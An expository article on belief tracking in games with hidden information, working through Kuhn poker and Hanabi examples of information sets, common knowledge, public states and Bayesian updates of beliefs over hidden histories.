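# Belief tracking in games with hidden information: what a player can infer from public information, and what exact inference costs

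## Games in which players see only part of what has happened

In a game of perfect information, such as chess, both players see every move and so always know the exact position. Poker is a game of imperfect information because players see their own cards and the betting but not the other hands. To judge how strong their position is, they have to reason about what those hands might be. Belief tracking means doing this systematically, by working out what could have happened, given everything a player has seen, and assigning a probability to each possibility.

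Hidden information is different from luck. Backgammon players cannot predict the dice, but both see every roll, so they know everything that has happened in the game. For that reason, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), people sometimes class dice games as perfect-information games. Diplomacy has no dice or cards, but its information is imperfect because all players commit to their moves at the same time, without knowing what the others have chosen.

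A chess player looks ahead from the position on the board, but a poker player has to consider every deal that fits their own cards and the betting so far, then choose a single action without knowing which deal is the actual one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) measures the loss from hidden information in a very small example. Chance flips a fair coin, and a player scores 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. A player who sees the coin scores 1 every time, while one who names heads with probability p without seeing it averages 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p). This equals 0.5 for every p, so no change of strategy can raise the average unless the player sees the coin.

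### Kuhn poker

Real poker is too large for worked examples, so game theorists often use a miniature version that the mathematician Harold Kuhn devised in 1950. The deck has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts one chip in the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. Player 1 then either checks (passes without betting) or bets one more chip. A player who faces a bet can fold, giving up the pot, or call, matching the bet and comparing cards. Only one bet is possible in a hand, so the betting can go just five ways:

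| Betting | Who wins | Chips won from the other player |
|---|---|---|
| check, check | higher card | 1 |
| check, bet, fold | Player 2 | 1 |
| check, bet, call | higher card | 2 |
| bet, fold | Player 1 | 1 |
| bet, call | higher card | 2 |

The game is small, but it involves bluffing. When both players play as well as possible, Player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand to Player 2.

### Histories, information sets and policies

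Several research communities study games like this, and they use different terms. The terms below follow *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019), which models a game as a world that moves from state to state as the players (or "agents", in the AI literature) act. Chance is another player in this model, with fixed and publicly known odds, so a shuffle or a deal counts as a move.

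A **history** is the full sequence of world states and actions from the start of the game to now. In Kuhn poker, for example, a history might be "Player 1 got the king, Player 2 got the queen, Player 1 bet." At that point neither player knows the full history, because each has seen only their own card.

An **observation** is what one player perceives after a step of the game. Player 2's first observation is their own card, which is private. Their next is Player 1's check or bet, which is public because both players see it and each can see that the other does.

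A player's **action-observation history** is everything that player has seen and done so far, in order. For Player 2 in the hand above, it is "I got the queen, then Player 1 bet". The history includes the player's own actions because they help the player interpret what they see. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a corridor of four cells, where a walker can tell only whether there is a wall immediately to the left or right. The two middle cells look identical, but a walker who remembers their own steps knows which one they are in. Most work on belief tracking assumes that players never forget what they saw and did, which game theorists call "perfect recall".

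An **information set** is the set of all histories that one player cannot tell apart because they give that player the same action-observation history. If s(h) is the player's action-observation history after history h, then the information set for a particular action-observation history s is {h : s(h) = s}. When Player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet, the information set has two members, one in which Player 1 bet with the jack and one in which Player 1 bet with the king. In chess, every information set has exactly one member.

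Kuhn poker has only 24 histories in which a player must make a decision. There are six ways to deal the two cards, and each deal has four decision points (at the start, after a check, after a bet, and after a check followed by a bet). The player to act knows their own card and the betting, but the other player could hold either of the two remaining cards. The 24 histories therefore pair up into 12 information sets, six for each player.

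A **policy** is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each action-observation history. For example, Player 1's policy for the opening move might be to always bet the king, always check the queen, and bet the jack one time in three. A policy can depend only on what the player has seen and done, so it must give the same probabilities at every history in an information set. Player 2 therefore cannot plan to call when Player 1 has the jack and fold when Player 1 has the king. A player in Kuhn poker has six information sets with two actions at each, which gives 2⁶ = 64 policies that involve no randomness. Any other policy is specified by six probabilities.

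An information set lists the possible histories but not their probabilities. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, point out that to reason about a move, a player must be able to reconstruct the histories that could have led to that point. To choose well, the player usually also needs to estimate how likely each one is.

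### Bayes' rule and one hidden card

The tool for weighing them is Bayes' rule, which first appeared in an essay by the British cleric Thomas Bayes, published after his death. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* presents it, the rule connects the probability of a hypothesis H given some evidence E with the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

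P(H), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence is known. P(E | H), the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, averaged over all the hypotheses. P(H | E), the posterior, is the updated probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

Suppose Player 2 in Kuhn poker holds the queen. Player 1's card is then the jack or the king, with probability 1/2 each. Suppose also that Player 2 knows Player 1's policy, and that it is the one above: always bet the king, and bet the jack one time in three. Player 1 bets. The overall probability of a bet was 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so the probability that Player 1 has the king is now

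(1 × 1/2) / (2/3) = 3/4.

The bet has moved the belief from even odds to three to one. These odds also explain why Player 1 would bluff at that rate. If Player 2 calls, they win two chips a quarter of the time and lose two chips otherwise, for an average loss of one chip. If they fold, they also lose one chip, so Player 2 can't counter the bluffing by choosing one over the other.

The prior in this calculation came from the rules of the game, but the likelihoods came from Player 1's policy, so different policies would have given different answers. If Player 1 always bet, whatever the card, the bet would have carried no information and the odds would have stayed even, whereas if Player 1 never bluffed, the bet would have identified Player 1's card.

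### The rules of Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who hold their cards facing outward so that each player sees every hand except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a benchmark for AI research, and much of the work on belief tracking since then has used it.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Each player holds five cards in a game with two or three players, and four cards in a game with four or five. A two-player game therefore begins with ten cards in the players' hands and 40 in the draw pile. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. It starts with eight hint tokens and three lives. On each turn the player must do one of three things.

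- *Give a hint.* The player spends a token, chooses a teammate, and names one colour or one rank. The player must then point out every card in that teammate's hand that matches. Hints about a colour or rank that the teammate does not hold are not allowed in the version that Bard and colleagues describe.
- *Discard.* The player puts a card from their own hand face up on the discard pile, draws a replacement, and recovers one token for the team. This option is closed while the team has all eight tokens.
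- *Play a card.* If the card is the next one needed for its colour, it goes on the stack. If it is not, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses a life. Either way the player draws a replacement. Completing a stack with a 5 earns back one token, unless the team already has eight.

The game ends when the team completes all five stacks or loses its third life. It also ends if the draw pile runs out, after each player has taken one last turn. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, so the maximum is 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores zero, but many researchers use a more lenient rule and count the cards it had already played, so scores from different papers are not always comparable. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) analysed 425 recorded games by human pairs. The average score was 18.5 under the published rule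 and 20.3 under the lenient one.

A hint in Hanabi must point to every card that matches it, so it also carries information about the cards it leaves out. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), which tests large language models on Hanabi, gives the example of a player who holds a yellow 5 and a red 1 and receives a hint about red. The player learns that the second card is red and the first is not. The hint does not apply to cards drawn later.

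Players learn more by counting the cards they can see. Fukushima and colleagues give an example in which hints have narrowed one card to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5. The player's other cards are all too new for any hint to apply to them. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack is at 3. The discard pile and the partner's hand show one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3. Subtracting all visible cards from the deck leaves two blue 4s, no blue 3, and one copy of each of the other six possibilities, for a total of eight cards. The red 2 and the two blue 4s would be safe to play, so the chance of a successful play is 3/8 if the player considers only the cards in view and the literal content of the hints.

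### Why Hanabi suits the subject

In Hanabi, players see everyone else's cards but not their own, which are the ones they have to act on. In poker, by contrast, players know their own hands but not their opponents'. The order of Hanabi's draw pile is also hidden, but players can't play cards directly from it. Players can find out little on their own, because they see the face of a card they hold only after playing or discarding it, too late to inform that decision. Kovařík and colleagues cite Hanabi as a game in which players get most of their information from the actions of others, unlike games of exploration, where players learn mainly by looking around for themselves.

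Hints alone are too few to identify both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards that a team must play to score 25 points. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. When the draw pile of a two-player game runs out, the players still hold ten cards, so they have played or discarded the other 40. A pair on course for 25 points has played at least 23 of those 40, since each player can add only one more card in the final turns, so it has discarded at most 17. Each discard recovers one hint token. The pair therefore has at most 17 recovered tokens, the eight it started with, and four from completed stacks, since completing the fifth stack ends the game.

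Good players infer some of what they can't see by asking why a teammate chose one action over another. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two levels of meaning in a hint. The first is its literal content, which would be true even if the teammate had chosen the hint at random. The second is what a player can infer from the teammate's decision to give this hint now, given that the teammate can see the cards.

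Bard and colleagues describe a position in which a player, Ben, holds a red 1, which is playable, and a yellow 1, which is not. If his teammate Ann told him about his 1s, the hint would point to both cards. If she tells him about his red card instead, he learns only its colour, but he can reasonably conclude that it is playable, since she would otherwise have had little reason to mention it. Experienced players also use a move they call the finesse. Ann tells a third player, Cara, that she has a 2. It is the red 2, which cannot be played yet, but Cara will probably take it for the white 2, which can. Ben sees Cara's red 2 and realises that she is about to make a mistake. Although he has received no hint himself, he can infer that he has the red 1 and should play it first, because that is the only sensible explanation for Ann's hint. He plays it, Cara's card becomes playable, and the team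 has placed two cards using one token.

For each of 9,017 plays in games between human pairs, Fukushima and colleagues computed the probability that the card would fail, using only the cards visible just before the play and the literal content of the hints given so far. The average was 31.4%, but only 5.3% of the plays failed. These were probably not typical players. The games come from hanab.live, a website whose community publishes its own system of conventions, and the logs don't show whether some pairs were also talking in a chat window. Even so, the gap of 26 percentage points is hard to explain unless the partners' choices carried a good deal of information beyond what the hints literally stated.

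## What public information tells every player

A Hanabi player trying to work out why a teammate gave a particular hint has to consider what the teammate could see and how the teammate expected everyone else to interpret the hint. Poker players reason similarly when they consider how their bet looks to an opponent with different cards. In principle this reasoning has no end, since each player's thinking depends on guesses about the others' thinking. It becomes manageable because players receive some information together, such as the betting or the cards on the table. Every player can rely on that information and knows that the others can too.

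### Public and private observations

Kovařík and colleagues built this distinction into their model, which they call a **factored-observation stochastic game**. "Stochastic" refers to the role of chance, and "factored" means that each observation has a public part and a private part. The model has these components:

| Component | What it specifies | Example from Kuhn poker |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Who takes part | Player 1 and Player 2 |
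| World states, including a starting state | Every situation the world can be in | Who holds which card, and the betting so far |
| Player function | Who acts in each state | Player 1 acts first after the deal |
| Actions | What each player can do in each state | Check or bet |
| Transition function | The probability of each next state, given the current state and the actions | Each of the six deals has probability 1/6 |
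| Reward function | What each player gains or loses at each step | The chips that change hands at the end |
| Observation function | What each player perceives after each step | A player's own card (private), a bet (public) |

At each step the active players choose their actions, simultaneously if there are several of them. The world moves to a new state, and the observation function produces one private observation for each of the N players and one public observation for all of them:

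O = (O_priv(1), …, O_priv(N), O_pub)

Player i receives a private observation O_priv(i) and a public observation O_pub, and can tell which is which. Every player observes something at every step, even if it is only that a step has taken place, so players can always count the steps. They don't necessarily learn their rewards. A thief who has stolen a wallet may not yet know how much money is in it.

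The model slightly extends the older partially observable stochastic game, in which each player receives a single undivided observation. Merging the two parts of each observation turns the new model back into the old one. The players still have the same information and choices, and their choices have the same results, but the model no longer records which information was public.

### The public tree

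A **public state** is the sequence of public observations so far. The **public tree** contains every possible public state, and each new public observation extends one of its branches. It shows the game as it looks to someone who watches the table but never sees anyone's cards.

In Kuhn poker, the public tree starts with the deal, which reveals only that each player has a card. It then branches into a check and a bet. A bet leads to a fold or a call. A check leads either to a second check, which ends the betting, or to a bet followed by a fold or a call. The tree therefore has four public states in which a player has to act and five in which the betting is over. If we ignore the cards players reveal at the end, the tree of histories consists of six copies of this public tree, one for each deal. Each player's own tree consists of three copies, one for each card they might hold.

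In each of the four public states in which someone has to act, the same six deals are possible:

| | Player 2: jack | Player 2: queen | Player 2: king |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: jack** | – | possible | possible |
| **Player 1: queen** | possible | – | possible |
| **Player 1: king** | possible | possible | – |

Player 1 knows which row is correct, and Player 2 knows which column, so each row is an information set for Player 1 and each column is one for Player 2. In every game of this type, each player's possible private information divides the histories that fit a public state into separate groups (Solinas, Rebstock and colleagues, 2023, *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games*). This is true even when it is not that player's turn, so Player 1 in Kuhn poker has 12 information sets before the betting ends, three for each public state, but acts in only six of them.

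### What everyone knows and what is common knowledge

Every player can know a fact without knowing that the others know it. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, illustrate this with a well-known puzzle. Several children in a group have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your head." He then asks repeatedly whether any child can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The children answer simultaneously and honestly, and they reason perfectly.

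Suppose that only Alice and Bob are muddy. Both say no to the first question, because each can see mud on the other. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have said yes, so she must be muddy too. Bob reasons the same way, and both say yes to the second question. With k muddy children, every child says no to the first k − 1 questions, and the muddy ones say yes to question k.

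If at least two children are muddy, the father has told them something that each of them could already see. Yet without his statement, none of them would ever say yes. If only Alice and Bob are muddy, Alice knows before he speaks that someone is muddy, because she can see Bob. But as far as she knows, she may be clean, in which case Bob sees no mud and doesn't know that anyone is muddy. So everyone knows that someone is muddy, but Alice doesn't know that Bob knows it.

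Counting the possibilities makes it easier to see what the statement adds. With three children, there are eight possible patterns of mud, from no muddy children to three. In this example, all three are muddy.

- The father's statement eliminates the pattern with no mud, which leaves seven.
- When everyone says no to the first question, the three patterns with one muddy child drop out, because that child would have seen two clean faces and said yes. Four patterns remain.
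- When everyone says no again, the three patterns with two muddy children drop out, and only the true pattern remains.

Without the father's statement, the first "no" would not eliminate any possibilities. A child who saw two clean faces could not rule out being clean as well, so the children would say no no matter whose faces were clean. Every later round would be equally uninformative.

Halpern and Moses describe these differences as levels of knowledge. At the first level, everyone knows a fact. At the second, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. With k muddy children, the fact that someone is muddy holds at level k − 1 before the father speaks but not at level k, the level the children need to solve the puzzle. A fact is **common knowledge** when it holds at every level. The father's statement makes it common knowledge that someone is muddy, because all the children hear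 it and know that the others hear it too. Telling each child separately, without the others noticing, would not help.

### Common knowledge without a public event

Kovařík and colleagues call information **public** when everyone receives it in a way that makes it obvious that it is common knowledge. Speaking aloud to a group, placing a card face up and moving a piece on a board all make information public. In their everyday example of a fact that two people know but haven't made public, a traveller knows that a friend would be happy to pick them up from the airport, and the friend knows that the traveller would be glad of the lift. If they have never talked about it, the traveller should probably take a taxi.

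In *Common knowledge revisited*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) consider messages between two people who both know that every message arrives within a fixed time, say one second. Alice sends Bob a message that doesn't mention when she sent it. After one second she knows that he has it. But Bob can't tell whether it arrived at once or took the full second, so for all he knows, she isn't sure yet. Each further level of "Alice knows that Bob knows" takes another second, so the fact that she sent the message never becomes common knowledge, even if the maximum delay is only a nanosecond.

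If the message does state when she sent it, and both of them use the same clock, the fact becomes common knowledge one second after that time, without any announcement. An onlooker who saw only the clock would not know there had been a message, but Alice and Bob have both worked out that they share the information.

### How the possibilities nest

The same distinctions apply to sets of histories. Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý (2018), in *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games*, link two histories whenever at least one player cannot tell them apart. The **common-knowledge set** of a history contains everything that a chain of such links can reach from it. If I is a player's information set at some point in the game, C the common-knowledge set and P the set of histories that fit the public state, then

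I ⊆ C ⊆ P.

I lies inside C because a single link connects any two histories in an information set. Linked histories also share a public state, because a player who cannot tell two histories apart has made the same observations in both, including the public ones. C therefore lies inside P.

The gap between I and C can be very large. *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) describes a game in which chance picks a whole number n from 1 to N. Player 1 privately learns n/2, rounded down, and Player 2 privately learns (n + 1)/2, rounded down. If n is 4, Player 1 knows that it is 4 or 5, and Player 2 knows that it is 3 or 4. Both know that n is less than 6, but Player 1 has to allow for n being 5, in which case Player 2 could not rule out 6. Likewise, Player 2 has to allow for n being 3, in which case Player 1 could not rule out 2. This reasoning continues in both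 directions until it includes every number from 1 to N. With N = 100, each player has narrowed n to at most two possibilities, yet the common-knowledge set contains all 100.

In Kuhn poker, C and P are the same, because one can get from any deal in the table above to any other by moving alternately along rows and columns. In the message example, C is smaller than P, because histories with and without a message both fit what the clock shows, but Alice and Bob can both tell whether there was a message.

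The public state limits which histories a player needs to consider. Private information can rule out more histories, but it can't make possible again any that the public observations have excluded. A player still has to consider some histories outside their own information set. If Player 2 holds the queen in Kuhn poker, Player 1 may hold the jack, and would then have to allow for Player 2 holding the king. To predict how often Player 1 would bluff with the jack, Player 2 therefore has to consider a deal that they know to be false. But neither player has to consider whether a different sequence of bets has taken place.

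Public information lets a program break a large game into smaller ones. Every player knows the public state and knows that the others can base their decisions on it, so the program can treat the play that follows from that state as mostly separate from the rest of the game. It isn't completely separate, because the probabilities of the hidden histories depend on how the players acted earlier.

### What the classical game tree leaves out

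Game theorists have traditionally modeled games with hidden information in extensive form, as a tree of all possible histories. Each information set groups the histories that the player to act cannot tell apart. This model doesn't specify what the other players know when that player acts, or when they learned it.

A classical game tree doesn't always show whether information is public. Suppose Player 1 sees a coin land and then moves, and then Player 2 moves. In one version, both players watch the coin land. In another, Player 2 learns the result only after Player 1 has moved, along with what the move was. Both versions have the same tree, because each player has the same information on their own turn. But while Player 1 is choosing, the result is public in the first version and private in the second. If both players saw the coin land, a program could treat heads and tails as two separate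 problems from that moment.

Kovařík and colleagues show that there is no reliable way to recover the missing information. In limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, the best existing method finds five public states along one history in which the players put in only the default bets. One would expect 12, and the five don't line up with the rounds of the game. Programmers had worked around the problem by relying on features specific to poker, such as the way players receive their cards, which made their methods hard to apply to other games. According to Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, work on new search methods revealed how poorly the older models suited them.

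The classical tree can be derived from the new model. Listing all the histories of a factored-observation game and then deleting everything that players know outside their own turns produces an ordinary extensive-form game. Every extensive-form game can arise in this way, except those in which players forget things or lose track of time.

Dividing a game by common-knowledge sets would give the smallest pieces, and Šustr and colleagues point out that smaller pieces are easier to solve. But finding those sets can mean following long chains of what one player thinks another might think. In Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board, it can be hard even to tell whether a given history belongs to the set. Public information doesn't require this work, because the rules of most games already make clear what players do in the open. Kovařík and colleagues therefore recommend dividing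 games by the public part of common knowledge. The resulting pieces may include histories that everyone could have ruled out, which takes extra computing time, but they never leave out a history that matters. If the person who writes the model marks very little as public, the pieces may be hardly smaller than the whole game.

### Information that only some players share

In three-player Hanabi, two players share some information that is hidden from the third. Hints, plays and discards are public. But if Ann, Ben and Cara are playing, Ann and Cara can both see Ben's hand, and each knows that the other can see it. His cards are common knowledge between the two of them, while Ben himself doesn't know what they are. The basic model divides information only into public and private, so it records Ben's hand as a private observation for Ann and another for Cara, and loses the fact that they share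 it.

Kovařík and colleagues suggest extending the basic model with a separate observation for every group of players. Three players can form seven groups, counting single players and all three together. In three-player Hanabi, the group of all three observes the hints, plays and discards, and each pair observes the third player's hand. The single-player groups observe nothing, because no hand is visible to only one player. In two-player Hanabi, each hand is visible to exactly one player, so the basic model is enough.

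Common knowledge can also be defined for a group, using only its members' links. Ann and Cara are each unsure of their own cards, so their links connect histories that differ in Ann's hand, Cara's hand or the draw pile, while Ben's hand stays the same along any chain of these links. Adding Ben's links lets his hand vary too, and at the start of the game the chains then reach every possible deal. Perrotin's *A Logical Analysis of Hanabi* likewise extends a simple logic of knowledge to cover common knowledge in any group of players.

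What players learn from a public action also depends on what they know about each other's policies. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) analyse a simplified version of the finesse that ignores colours. Ben has a 1 and Cara has a 2. Ann's policy is to tell Ben if he has no 1, and otherwise to tell Cara about her 2. All three players see her give the hint to Cara. If Ben knows Ann's policy, he can conclude that he has a 1. If he doesn't, he can't tell from the hint whether he has one. Even if Ben knows her policy, Ann can't count on him to play his 1 before Cara plays the 2 unless she knows that he knows it.

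## How a belief over hidden histories is updated

In the simplified finesse, Ben could conclude that he had a 1 only because he knew how Ann chose her hints. Similarly, to work out how likely a possible history is, a player needs to know the probability of each chance event in it and the players' policies, which give the probability of each action.

### Reach probabilities, beliefs and ranges

The **reach probability** of a history is the probability that the game will follow it if all players stick to their policies. Solinas and colleagues write it as a product, with one factor for chance and one for each of the N players:

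P(h) = P_c(h) × P_1(h) × … × P_N(h)

The chance factor P_c(h) is the product of the probabilities of all the chance events in the history, such as the deal. Player 1's factor is the product of the probabilities that Player 1's policy gives to the actions Player 1 took, and the other players' factors work the same way. A player who has not acted has a factor of 1. In Kuhn poker, each deal has probability 1/6. If Player 1 bets with the jack one time in three, the history "Player 1 got the jack, Player 2 got the queen, Player 1 bet" has a reach probability of 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18.

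To turn reach probabilities into a belief, one drops the histories that don't fit what has happened and divides each remaining reach probability by their total, so that the results add up to 1. Player i's **private belief** covers the histories in that player's information set:

b_i(h) = P(h) / Σ P(h′), summing over every h′ in the information set

The **public belief** covers every history that fits the public state:

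B(h) = P(h) / Σ P(h′), summing over every h′ that fits the public state

The public belief is the probability distribution over histories that an onlooker would hold if they knew every player's policy but saw only the public observations. Every player can compute it by ignoring their private information. A player can then recover their private belief by removing the histories that conflict with their own cards and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

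Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate the difference between private and public beliefs with dice. Two players each roll two dice, show one and hide the other. Player 2 doesn't know Player 1's hidden die, so Player 2's information set has six histories. An onlooker who sees only the shown dice doesn't know either hidden die, so 36 histories fit the public state. Before anyone acts, the private belief gives each of the six histories a probability of 1/6, and the public belief gives each of the 36 a probability of 1/36.

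A player's **range** lists that player's factor for each action-observation history that fits the public state. One number per action-observation history is enough because a player who remembers everything has taken the same actions, with the same probabilities, in every history they cannot tell apart. The numbers need not add up to 1. For example, if Player 1 always bets with the king, never with the queen and one time in three with the jack, then Player 1's range after a bet is 1 for the king, 0 for the queen and 1/3 for the jack. The ranges of all players, combined with the chance factors, determine the public belief.

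### The two-part update

Players don't have to recompute every reach probability from the start of the game after each move. Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, give a rule for updating the previous belief instead. Suppose that player i has the belief b(h). Another player, j, then takes action a, and player i makes an observation o. Before these events, the probability that h was the true history and that both a and o would follow was

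b(h) × π_j(a | s_j(h)) × P(o | h, a)

Here s_j(h) is player j's action-observation history after h, and π_j(a | s_j(h)) is the probability that player j's policy gives to the action a at that point. The last factor is the probability of the observation, given the history and the action. Player i now knows that a and o did happen, so the new belief is this product divided by its total over all the histories player i considered possible:

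b_new(h, a) = b(h) × π_j(a | s_j(h)) × P(o | h, a) / Σ b(h′) × π_j(a | s_j(h′)) × P(o | h′, a)

This is Bayes' rule with the action and the observation together as the evidence. The policy factor captures what player i can learn from player j's choice. The observation factor depends only on the rules of the game.

Suppose a Hanabi player who has seen neither of the two green 2s watches a teammate play a card and draw a green 2 from a pile of 20 cards. The chance of that draw was 1/20 if the player's own hidden hand contains one green 2, since only the other was in the pile, and 2/20 if it contains none, since both were in the pile. Seeing the draw therefore halves the odds that the player holds one green 2 rather than none. It also rules out every history in which the player holds both.

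The hidden history can also include the whole order of the draw pile from the start. No chance events then remain after the shuffle, and the observation factor is 1 if the history fits what the player sees and 0 if it doesn't. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses this kind of notation, in which the belief covers all the randomness.

A **grounded belief** leaves out the policy factor and depends only on the rules, the visible cards and the literal content of hints. Fukushima and colleagues used grounded beliefs to compute how likely human plays in Hanabi were to fail.

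The public belief follows the same rule, with the public observation in place of player i's own. It must also account for player i's actions, because an onlooker can learn something about player i's cards from them, though player i learns nothing new. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues, 2019) proves that a player's own policy does not affect their private belief, because its factor is the same for every history in the information set and cancels in the division. If Player 1's policy in Kuhn poker is never to bet the queen, but they bet it by mistake, they should still think that Player 2 is equally likely to have the jack or the king. The public belief, which assumes that Player 1 followed the policy, gives the true deal a probability of zero.

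Actions by a player with no private information cancel in the same way. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) studies games in which only Player 1 knows a hidden fact. In these games, the posterior belief depends on Player 1's policy but not on Player 2's.

### A full example in Kuhn poker

Suppose again that Player 1 always bets the king, never bets the queen and bets the jack one time in three. The table shows how the probabilities of the six possible deals change when Player 1 bets.

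| Player 1's card | Player 2's card | Chance of the deal | Probability of a bet | Reach probability | Public belief after the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jack | queen | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/18 | 1/8 |
| jack | king | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/18 | 1/8 |
| queen | jack | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| queen | king | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| king | jack | 1/6 | 1 | 3/18 | 3/8 |
| king | queen | 1/6 | 1 | 3/18 | 3/8 |

The reach probabilities add up to 8/18, the overall probability of a bet. Dividing each by 8/18 gives the last column.

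The bet changes the public belief about Player 2's card, even though Player 2 has not acted. Before the bet, the onlooker thought each card equally likely. The rows now add up to 3/8 for the jack, 1/2 for the queen and 1/8 for the king. The bet suggests that Player 1 has the king, so Player 2 probably doesn't. It also shows that Player 1 doesn't have the queen, so Player 2 is more likely to have it. The onlooker should update their belief about the face-down card in the same way, since the deal treats that card and Player 2's alike.

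Neither player's belief about Player 2's card has changed. Player 2 has known the card all along, and Player 1, if holding the king, still thinks the jack and the queen equally likely, as the last two rows show.

What Player 2 learns about Player 1's card depends on their own:

- With the jack, Player 2 can be certain that Player 1 has the king, because only one row with a jack for Player 2 has a probability above zero.
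- With the queen, the remaining rows have probabilities of 1/8 and 3/8, so the king is three times as likely as the jack, as Bayes' rule gave before.
- With the king, Player 2 can be certain that Player 1 has the jack and is bluffing.

If Player 1 checks instead, Player 1 cannot hold the king. Player 1 checks the jack two times in three and always checks the queen, so the reach probabilities are 2/18 for each deal that gives Player 1 the jack and 3/18 for each deal that gives Player 1 the queen. Dividing by their total of 10/18 gives a probability of 1/5 for each jack deal and 3/10 for each queen deal.

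Player 2 may now bet. Suppose they always bet with the king, never with the queen, and one time in three with the jack, which is Player 2's best strategy after a check. The two-part update multiplies the belief in each history by the probability that Player 2 bets in that history. The observation factor is 1 throughout, because the players see only the bet.

| Player 1's card | Player 2's card | Belief after the check | Probability that Player 2 bets | Product | Belief after the bet |
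|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jack | queen | 1/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| jack | king | 1/5 | 1 | 2/10 | 1/3 |
| queen | jack | 3/10 | 1/3 | 1/10 | 1/6 |
| queen | king | 3/10 | 1 | 3/10 | 1/2 |

If Player 1 has the queen, they should therefore believe that Player 2 has the king with probability 3/4 and is bluffing with the jack with probability 1/4. Player 2 faces the same odds with the queen after an opening bet.

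### The same action under a different policy

If Player 1 bets with every card, the bet leads to the same public state, but each of the six deals now has a reach probability of 1/6. The public belief therefore stays at 1/6 for each deal, and neither Player 2 nor the onlooker learns anything from the bet.

Garrido-Merchán gives an example with another policy, under which Player 1 always checks with the jack or the queen and checks with the king two times in three. After a check, the probabilities for Player 1's card are 3/8 for the jack, 3/8 for the queen and 1/4 for the king. These are the onlooker's beliefs, although Garrido-Merchán presents them as Player 2's. Player 2 can also rule out the card they hold, so if they hold the queen, they should give the jack a probability of 0.6 and the king 0.4. Under the policy in the worked example, a check would have ruled out the king.

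*Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) assumes that the public belief is the same whatever strategies the players use, an assumption that fails even in Kuhn poker.

A policy can also leave a belief undefined. If a player's policy is to bet with every card but the player checks, every history that fits the check has a reach probability of zero, and Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero. Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues mix a little uniform randomness into every policy and take the limit of the belief as the randomness goes to zero. In this example, random play makes a check equally likely with each card, so the belief stays at 1/6 for each deal. They acknowledge that choosing uniform randomness is ad hoc. If Player 1 were more likely to check by mistake with the queen than with the other cards, the same method would give a different belief.

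### Why the belief has to cover what others have seen

A person acting alone in an uncertain world needs only a probability for each possible state of the world. With other players, this is not enough. Foerster and colleagues point out that those players' actions also depend on internal states that no one else can observe.

In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two rescuers each receive a private signal about which of two doors is the correct one. The doors are equally likely at first, and each signal is right 80% of the time. A rescuer whose signal points left gives the left door a probability of 0.8. Suppose that they then watch their partner walk to whichever door the partner's own signal indicated. To interpret this, the rescuer needs a probability for each combination of door and signal:

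| Correct door | Partner's signal | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| left | right | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| right | left | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| right | right | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |

The partner will go left with probability 0.68. If that happens, the probability the rescuer assigns to the left door rises to 0.64/0.68, or about 94%. If the partner goes right, it falls to 0.16/0.32, or 50%. To work this out, the rescuer must keep track of what the partner might have seen as well as the doors' probabilities.

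An onlooker cannot keep a separate list of probabilities for each rescuer's signal either. The two signals agree 68% of the time because both depend on the same door. Separate lists would give 50%, since each signal is equally likely to point left or right.

In longer games, a policy can use everything a player has seen and done, so a belief has to cover whole histories. This requirement is easy to miss in Kuhn poker, because the deal and the betting together determine everything both players have seen.

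### Beliefs about beliefs

If other players act on their beliefs, a player who wants to predict them has to form beliefs about those beliefs. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) represents this by extending the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of one agent making decisions in a world it can only partly observe. In an **interactive POMDP**, an agent has beliefs about the physical world and about models of the other agents, and these models can include those agents' own beliefs.

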